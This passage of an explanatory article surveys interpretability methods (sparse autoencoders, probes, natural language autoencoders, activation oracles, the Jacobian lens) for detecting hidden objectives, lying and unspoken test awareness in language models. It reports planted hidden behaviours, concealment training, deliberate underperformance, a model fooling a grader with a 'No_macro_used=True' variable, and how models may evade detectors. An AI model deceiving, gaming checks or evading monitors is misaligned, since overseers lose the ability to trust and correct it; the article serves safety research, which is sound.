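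Smith and colleagues also propose testing detectors without labelling individual lies, by using games in which lying helps a player to win. If two equally good players each win half their games, and one starts winning more after gaining access to a lie detector, the detector must be useful. About 800 games would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 55%. However, the detector might only learn to recognise the player's role, such as the werewolf in the game Werewolf, so researchers would have to test it on other games too.

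Anomalous concept detection is better tested first on planted behaviour, because researchers can then measure both misses and false alarms. A detector that can't find a simple planted task is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. But success on planted tasks wouldn't show that the method detects scheming, and a model trained against a detector may stop triggering it while the behaviour continues.

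### Which evaluations have to wait

When Colognese proposed the animal-fact experiment, it was largely true that weak SAEs prevented testing, but they are no longer a good reason not to run the experiment on an open chat model. If the detector flagged most of the hidden animal facts in time and few ordinary answers, the result would be informative even with an imperfect dictionary. A failure would be harder to interpret unless the researchers had also tested each stage.

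Many other experiments on hidden cognition don't need a dictionary. *Where's the Plan?* used only probes and activation swapping. A commenter on the benchmark post proposed training a model to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Researchers would train a probe to read the solution from the activations, then train the model to refuse such problems. If the probe still worked, the model would probably still be solving them. Another commenter objected that a probe might pick up something that merely correlates with the answer. The proposer replied that a linear probe can't do much computation, so if the problem is hard enough, the model must have done nearly all of it.

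Tests with plenty of labelled lies don't have to wait for a better dictionary either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with raw activations at one layer of Gemma 2 27B and found that the latents gave no clear overall improvement. They helped some probes in a setting that pressures models to lie about harmful topics, but elsewhere they mostly did slightly worse or about the same.

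Researchers need better dictionaries to test whether anomalous concept detection can find rare concepts that nobody specified in advance. Overseers also need them before they can treat the absence of alarms as evidence that a model has no hidden task, because a detector also raises no alarm when the dictionary lacks the relevant latent. Even with a perfect dictionary, researchers would have too few confirmed cases of strategic deception to test whether a detector catches it.

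## Detection experiments that used sparse autoencoders

Nobody appears to have published the full paired-model test, but researchers have used SAEs in several experiments that resemble parts of it. In some, they hid an objective in a model and asked auditors to find it. In others, they trained classifiers on SAE latents and compared them with ordinary probes. SAEs sometimes helped people find things they hadn't thought to look for, but when people could specify in advance what they wanted to detect, a simpler method usually did as well or better.

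### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran the best-known audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit fictional flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about the flaws from invented documents. One supposed flaw was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective.

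Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

The game doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because every team that could use them could also search the data. Marks later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning instead of its exact words, was a good baseline in the audit. His main conclusion was that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

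Searching the training data worked because the data contained documents about the flaws. If a model developed a plan of its own, the data might contain nothing about it, and outside auditors rarely have a company's training data. The audit shows that SAEs can be part of a successful investigation, but it is weak evidence that the investigators needed them.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

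Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead, so they could run the same audit many times with different tools. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models.

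The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second language model wrote many openings for documents, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. The SAE tool, which used Goodfire's dictionary, gave "little benefit" on any type of model.

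The SAE tool did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one run out of 16. With the SAE tool, it saw labels about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show a tool making a difference, and two tools that needed no access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 runs each.

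In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE tool gave the agent a useful clue, a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This matches a failure at the last stage of the detector described earlier, where the label is correct but the judge misses it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of their tools.

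The SAE tool resembles Colognese's list of active concepts, but its design may have hidden some of what his judge would look for. It collected the 50 strongest latents at each token while the model answered 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may leave no trace in those latents. The tool also discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme, assuming they were noise. This makes the output easier to read, but it might also remove tokens where an out-of-place concept was active, because that concept might not fit with the other latents.

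The other tools helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, since this training makes a model inclined to reproduce similar documents. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had then gone through the stronger training against confession. No tool raised the agent's success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 audit game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. An overseer therefore can't assume that good prompting will replace access to a model's internals.

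### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Probes are a tougher comparison for SAEs because they use the same activations. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both methods on the practical task of recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. They expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought a classifier that used only a few SAE latents might do better on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary probe uses every dimension of the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier limited to a few latents for concepts such as danger or violence should be less prone to this.

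The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, with Gemma Scope SAEs and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous request. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that the classifiers had not been trained on.

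The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 latents fit them well and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, though the team had predicted the opposite.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept. Another is that it does, but in a way the dictionary fails to capture. To check whether the dictionary loses information, the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so some of the relevant information was in the part of the activation that the SAE didn't reconstruct.

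That can't be the whole explanation, because a sparse classifier might lose to an ordinary probe even with a perfect dictionary. Marks raised this objection, arguing that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts, not whether the SAE has found the model's concepts.

An invented example shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose 100 independent concepts are each weakly associated with harmful intent. Each is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, and a perfect dictionary has a latent for each. The score below is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

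| Latents the classifier uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Suppose the evidence that a request is harmful is spread across 100 hints, each captured perfectly by one SAE latent. An ordinary probe can combine all 100, while a classifier limited to 20 latents does worse because it ignores the other 80. The DeepMind side replied that a result slightly behind the probe would have been acceptable, but that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs had missed the right concepts. For an overseer who needs an alarm for harmful requests, the SAE classifier's worse performance matters more than the reason for it, and the probe also took little compute to run.

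The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this before the final comparison. They note that the correction may have helped the ordinary probes too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

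Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the probing result. They also cited other teams' negative results, known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the shortage of practical tasks on which SAEs clearly beat a good alternative. They still expected SAEs to be good for exploring unexplained failures. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, so the company had not abandoned SAEs.

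### Probes on 113 tasks

A single task could easily be a bad match for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They mainly tested Gemma 2 9B, again with Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

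Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best would favour SAEs unfairly. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing among several methods. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on one set of examples and then tested it on another. They did this with five ordinary methods, and again with SAE probes as additional options. If SAE probes are useful, including them should improve the results.

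With plenty of balanced examples, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly, which can happen when a weaker method is selected by luck. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

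They also often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't show this, so an overseer who relied on the label would miss the concept whenever the model worked in French.

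*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the study, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in the researchers' earlier post. Their results on spurious patterns were similarly negative. An SAE latent helped them notice that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, but they later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same errors. The latent still classified the mislabelled sentences better than the probe did, which is one of the few clear points in its favour.

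### How much the dictionary matters

Both teams tried several SAEs to check whether a better dictionary would reverse these comparisons. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without any real answers from the model. When the DeepMind team trained them further on chat conversations, the single best latent became much better at recognising harmful intent, but this closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as adapting the old ones. Adding the harmful-intent prompts themselves to the SAE's training data made no clear difference.

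Kantamneni and colleagues found that increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to a million hardly changed probe performance, while a higher L0 improved it. They also compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The training text therefore had a larger effect than the design, which fits the earlier finding that dictionaries often miss concepts that were rare in their training data. But all of these dictionaries were much smaller than Anthropic's largest from 2024, which had 34 million latents. The tasks also involved fairly common concepts, so the results are weak evidence about whether a wider dictionary would help with rare ones.

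### Why one study favoured SAEs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion with some of the same dictionaries. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. Classifiers trained on Gemma Scope latents had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.8 and outperformed both a word-count method and classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

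The two methods used different tokens, though. For the SAE classifiers, Gallifant and colleagues added up each latent's strength over the whole text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Their classifier on the original activations used only the last token. If the toxic phrase came early in a long message, the SAE classifier could use the latents from the phrase itself, while the other classifier could use only what the model had carried forward to the last token.

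Kantamneni and colleagues had already measured how much the choice of tokens can affect comparisons between SAE probes and ordinary probes. When both used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also select which tokens to use. The researchers found no significant benefit from recording latents simply as on or off.

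The extra tokens are therefore the most likely reason for Gallifant and colleagues' result, although nobody has repeated their exact experiment with a stronger baseline. The study does show that SAE latents can support a useful safety classifier. The study's toxicity classifier, trained on English text, lost a moderate amount of accuracy in other languages, whereas the "living room" latent failed almost completely in French. A classifier that combines many latents may be less vulnerable to gaps in any one of them.

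### Tests on lying

Recognising a toxic message is easier than recognising a model's own lie, because the toxic words are in the text. *The Secret Agenda* tested lying directly with a hidden-role game based on Secret Hitler. The researchers gave each model an invented record of the first rounds and told it it was the secret leader of one side. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only twice.

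Most of the Gemma Scope latents labelled as deception stayed inactive during these lies. The researchers also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 deception-related latents in Goodfire's dictionary down or up. The model kept claiming to be on the other side, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

If the labelled latents were already inactive during the lies, as they were on Gemma, turning them down would have had little effect, so the dictionary may still contain a latent for lying under another label. But an overseer who searched the same dictionary for "deception" would have picked the same latents and, in that case, also seen them inactive.

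The researchers got better results when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and compared all the latents on prompts where it made the trade with those on prompts where it refused. The two groups separated fairly clearly in plots. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data", and may have reflected how the prompts were worded. Agreeing to an illegal trade also isn't the same as deceiving someone. The researchers didn't report how accurately the latents would classify new prompts.

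The DeepMind report also mentions an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAE probes. This fits the results on other topics, so an overseer with good labelled examples of lying should start with an ordinary probe. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* warns that linear probes may fail if a model's deceptive features are entangled with syntax or safety protocols.

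### Latents for a bad persona and for being tested

The most persuasive successes come from researchers who searched without choosing a concept in advance. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studied why fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. It used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning and find the latents whose activity had changed most.

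Several of these latents seemed to represent morally bad characters. One, which the researchers called a "toxic persona" latent, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Amplifying it made a normal model behave badly, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Its activity could also help predict whether a fine-tuned model would turn out misaligned. The SAE suggested the concept, and the researchers could then use the latent as a detector. However, the models were not hiding anything, and asking them a few questions would also have revealed the problem.

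Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to detecting hidden cognition. The company wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests because it had recognised them as tests. A model can recognise a test without saying so, so reading its answers can't settle the question. Anthropic compared the activity of SAE latents at different stages of training, on prompts from its tests for misaligned behaviour. Some of the latents that had grown more active were related to fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

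The suppression experiment matters more than the labels because the change in behaviour is evidence that the model was using this information. The result gave Anthropic a reason to trust its own test results on a then-frontier model somewhat less. It does not mean that the model was scheming, since there are many reasons a model may behave differently in a scenario it considers fictional.

### Known and unknown concepts

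Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these mixed results are less contradictory than they look, because SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good ones for discovering unknown concepts. They distinguish tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Checking whether a text mentions dogs starts with a known concept, and there are many ways to do it without an SAE. If researchers want to learn what makes people click on a headline, the concept is what they are looking for, and an SAE can supply thousands of candidates.

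An unknown concept can be a familiar one whose relevance the researcher hasn't guessed. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not have guessed that surprising headlines attract more clicks. Peng and colleagues also explain why other methods suit known concepts better. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, so a probe on the original activation starts with an advantage.

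Most of the evidence fits this distinction. SAEs did badly in the probing experiments, which tested for a concept chosen in advance, and better in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, which used them to find one. The main exception is AuditBench, where the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour. That task should have suited an SAE, but the tool barely helped.

One difference may be that the successful studies could shorten the list of candidate latents. Researchers studying headlines can check which latents predict clicks over thousands of examples. OpenAI could compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. Anthropic could compare successive stages of training and test whether suppressing a latent changed the model's behaviour. By contrast, the AuditBench agent had a list of latents from one model and had to judge for itself which looked odd. Colognese's judge would be in much the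 same position, but would also have a description of the visible task.

Hidden cognition can be known or unknown, depending on how much the overseer has already seen. Before the first incident, the overseer can name a broad worry such as deception, but can't list the concepts in a particular plan. The operators of Colognese's energy grid would have no reason to build a probe for an AI that silences alarms during inspections. Once they have found one such case and collected more, the concept is known, and the evidence favours training a probe for it.

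In an intermediate case, researchers know what they want to detect but have no examples that isolate it. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability comes from such cases, and attributes only about 35% of it to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. His example is a model that might tell people either what it believes or what they would believe. If the two agree on every question that people can check, no set of labelled answers will separate them, and a probe could learn either one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would happen much in practice if developers put as much effort into creating examples as into interpretability. The shortage of confirmed cases of strategic deception suggests that creating them is hard.

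An SAE with unreliable latents is much more useful for discovering that a model has a hidden behavior than for catching each instance of it. Suppose the latent for a concept that would reveal a hidden task is active in only 10% of the conversations where a model pursues that task. A monitor relying on this latent would miss the other 90%. But if researchers had 50 such conversations to study and the misses were independent, they would have a 99.5% chance of seeing the latent at least once. They could then look for more examples and build a better detector. This approach works for a fault that recurs in many conversations before it does serious harm. An overseer who has to stop a hidden plan the first time a model tries it would have only a 10% chance of detecting it with this latent.

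## Reading a model without a sparse autoencoder

Research on detecting hidden cognition can continue without better SAEs, because there are other ways to read activations. A probe is trained to detect one property that researchers can illustrate with examples. Some newer methods turn an activation into words. One researcher argues that a model's own neurons are readable as they are, which would remove much of the reason for training SAEs. All of these approaches avoid some of the faults of SAEs but have other faults.

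### Probes for deception

The simplest probe is a single direction in activation space. Researchers record activations from responses they have labelled deceptive and from others they have labelled honest, then subtract one average from the other:

w = average deceptive activation − average honest activation

score = w · x

If a new activation x scores above some threshold, the probe flags it. Once the labelled examples exist, the probe takes very little compute. In the hypothetical model used earlier, w has 8,192 numbers, while the SAE for one site has 275 billion.

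In 2025, Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using simple factual statements that the model made under an instruction to be honest or dishonest. It then tested the probe in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or underperformed on purpose. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. That is a strong result for a large open model, but a service with a million honest conversations a day would still get 10,000 false alarms. The result also depends on accurate labels, and confirmed cases of strategic deception are scarce.

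A probe can't search for a concept that nobody has named. Suppose a model adds 5 units of some new concept, with direction u, to the activation x. The score becomes:

w · x + 5(w · u)

If u is at right angles to w, the second term is zero, and the score stays the same however strongly the model represents the concept. If u lies partly along w, the score may rise, but the overseer sees only a deception alarm and learns nothing about the new concept.

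### Turning an activation into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), published in May 2026, don't need labelled examples of the property an overseer is looking for. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from two copies of the subject model. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation goes into the prompt in place of the vector for one token, and the verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the site under study. It reads the explanation without seeing the original text or activation, and produces a vector of its own. Training tries to make that vector match the original:

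loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from this loss by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through its separate word choices. This training makes explanations that lead to a smaller error more likely.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a token. They therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this fine-tuning, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the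 activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%.

Two copies of a model trained together could develop a private code that carries meaning through word order or odd phrasing. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

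### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an NLA to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to find out how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations, picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and had a language model grade the NLA's explanations for those tokens. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test.

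Measured awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text, and spoken awareness exceeded 5% in only one of the 16. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured awareness of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was below 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

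A transcript counts as test-aware if any of its 50 explanations is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to grading mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware by mistake. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that the real error rate is smaller. The model may also recognise SWE-bench simply because its problems have a familiar format.

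A more serious worry is that the verbaliser, itself a language model, can add inferences that are not in the activation. If an activation contained only "engineer", "affair" and "shutdown", the verbaliser might add that this sounds like a test. To check for this, the researchers added a direction for test awareness to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same. So the measure follows something about the model's state, though a score of 20% does not mean the model is aware of a test 20% of the time.

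The measure also misses cases. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, spoken awareness was higher than measured awareness. The measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the spoken suspicion did not mention it.

Some findings are closer to what Colognese hoped to detect. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Nothing in the visible text discussed a grader, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead one. An overseer could have found the violation without an NLA by comparing the code with the instructions, but the explanations added a possible motive that can't be determined from the code alone.

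In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Even before the prompt gave any plausible clue, the explanations repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was Russian, which nobody would have thought to train a probe to detect. These references led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

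### The audit for a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's audit of the model that exploited fictional flaws in reward models, this time with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model behaved oddly because it knew about documented flaws in reward models and was exploiting them.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE's latents revealed individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of bias in reward models that connected them.

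The SAE had a disadvantage in this audit. Both tools were trained on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the flaws. In an earlier version of the audit, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. The comparison is still fair in practice, because an overseer can always copy the model but may not know which training text matters.

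Two other choices may have helped the NLA. The researchers placed it just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found the relevant concept. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Someone overseeing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to help them choose the right layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then made no further changes to the rules.

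At a success rate of 12%, most attempts still fail. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a 92% chance of including at least one correct report, compared with 46% at a success rate of 3%. But the auditor would have no direct way to tell which of the 20 reports, if any, were right. The agent also didn't need NLAs when it could search the documents used to teach the model about the flaws. A search for "reward model" found them almost immediately.

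### Invented text and the cost of reading

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For example, an explanation of a poem about a carrot mentioned a "white jacket" that was not in the prompt. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in the NLA for Opus 4.6, statements about general topics were right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Anyone can check these statements against the input text, but statements about the model's intentions can't be checked that way, and there is no reason to assume they are more reliable.

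Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee true explanations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude supplied deliberately false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one with a normal start, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were false or nearly false. Even with the normal start, the share of claims judged true fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

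An explanation can contain false claims and still rebuild an activation well. Its last paragraph usually quotes the current token correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only these last paragraphs explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also be wrong in a consistent way that the reconstructor can decode.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for it. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was right far more often, although it explained less of the variance. A better subject model may therefore help a lot, but an overseer can't tell from the training loss whether it has. Another post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, claims that changing the reward reduced confabulation, and a full paper is still to come.

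Training an NLA isn't necessarily more expensive than training an SAE. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. By the formula 12ndT, an SAE with a million latents for the same model would take about 750 GPU-hours on 16 billion tokens. (Neither figure includes preparing the training data, and the NLA also needs its warm start.)

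An SAE encodes an activation with one large matrix product, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Running an NLA on every token of a 100,000-token session would therefore mean generating about 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an overseer has to choose which activations to read.

### Activation oracles

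An activation oracle is a language model that answers a question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware of a test?", instead of describing the activation freely. Adam Karvonen and co-authors named the method. Researchers train the oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they know from the surrounding conversation. For example, if the system prompt told a chatbot to discuss quantum mechanics, they know what answer to expect when they ask about the topic.

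This needs labelled data, but one oracle can answer questions about many properties, including some that never came up in training. It therefore falls between a probe and an NLA. The overseer still has to think of the question, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, slightly rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. One oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A free description that mentions Russian is better evidence that the user is Russian than a "yes" to a direct question, because nobody suggested Russian to the verbaliser.

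### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second language model or any labels. Wes Gurnee and co-authors introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as though it were already in the final layer's format. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at the middle layer would affect the final layer, at that token and at later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer:

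J = average of ∂(final activation) ÷ ∂(activation at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · x))

W is the subject model's own matrix for turning its final activation into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging across prompts matters because the effect in a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with its specific use of the concept there.

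In a model trained to please biased reward models, as in the audit, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, previously concealed harmful tendencies appeared.

The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name. "Alarm" may appear, but a plan to silence an alarm during an inspection would have to show up as separate words, as it would in an SAE's list. The results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

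Much of what a model represents also lies outside this set of words. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using the set, it could still converse normally but lost its more complex reasoning. If that holds generally, a deliberate, multi-step plan would probably involve words the lens can show, but a habit learned in training might not. The lens would then be more useful for detecting scheming than trained bias. Outsiders can try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

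### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

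Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. One of its best-known examples was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

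Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation". During training, a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones, and the last can look nothing like the first. Under superposition, a neuron's meanings would instead be unrelated concepts that share it because they rarely occur together. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" there too.

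If he is right, an overseer could read the neurons directly, without training a dictionary. The hypothetical 80-layer model would have about 2.6 million neurons, or 5.2 million poles. Describing every pole would cost about $1,000 at Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million latents. Even the most careful method described earlier, at just under $125 per thousand, would cost about $650,000, far less than the $9 million for training SAEs at every layer.

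*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace how a model reaches an answer. The paper came out nine months before Cammarata's essay, so it isn't a replication. A sparse set of neurons may also still be hard to label.

### The dispute over superposition

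Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its example neurons still have more than one meaning.

Much depends on the definition here, because almost any collection of things has something in common if one looks long enough. Finding a shared theme afterwards therefore proves little. A description has to predict new cases, including cases where the neuron should stay inactive. "V shape" did well by this standard, since it fits the pool table and excludes the dobermann. Someone would have to run the same test on a random sample of language neurons, with random directions for comparison. The comparison is needed because Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents from untrained models got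 similar interpretability grades to latents from trained ones.

The size of the improvement also depends on how interpretability is measured. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the earlier project scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activity, while the new figure counts neurons with one main meaning, so much of the difference may come from the change in measure. The 90% figure is for a different model.

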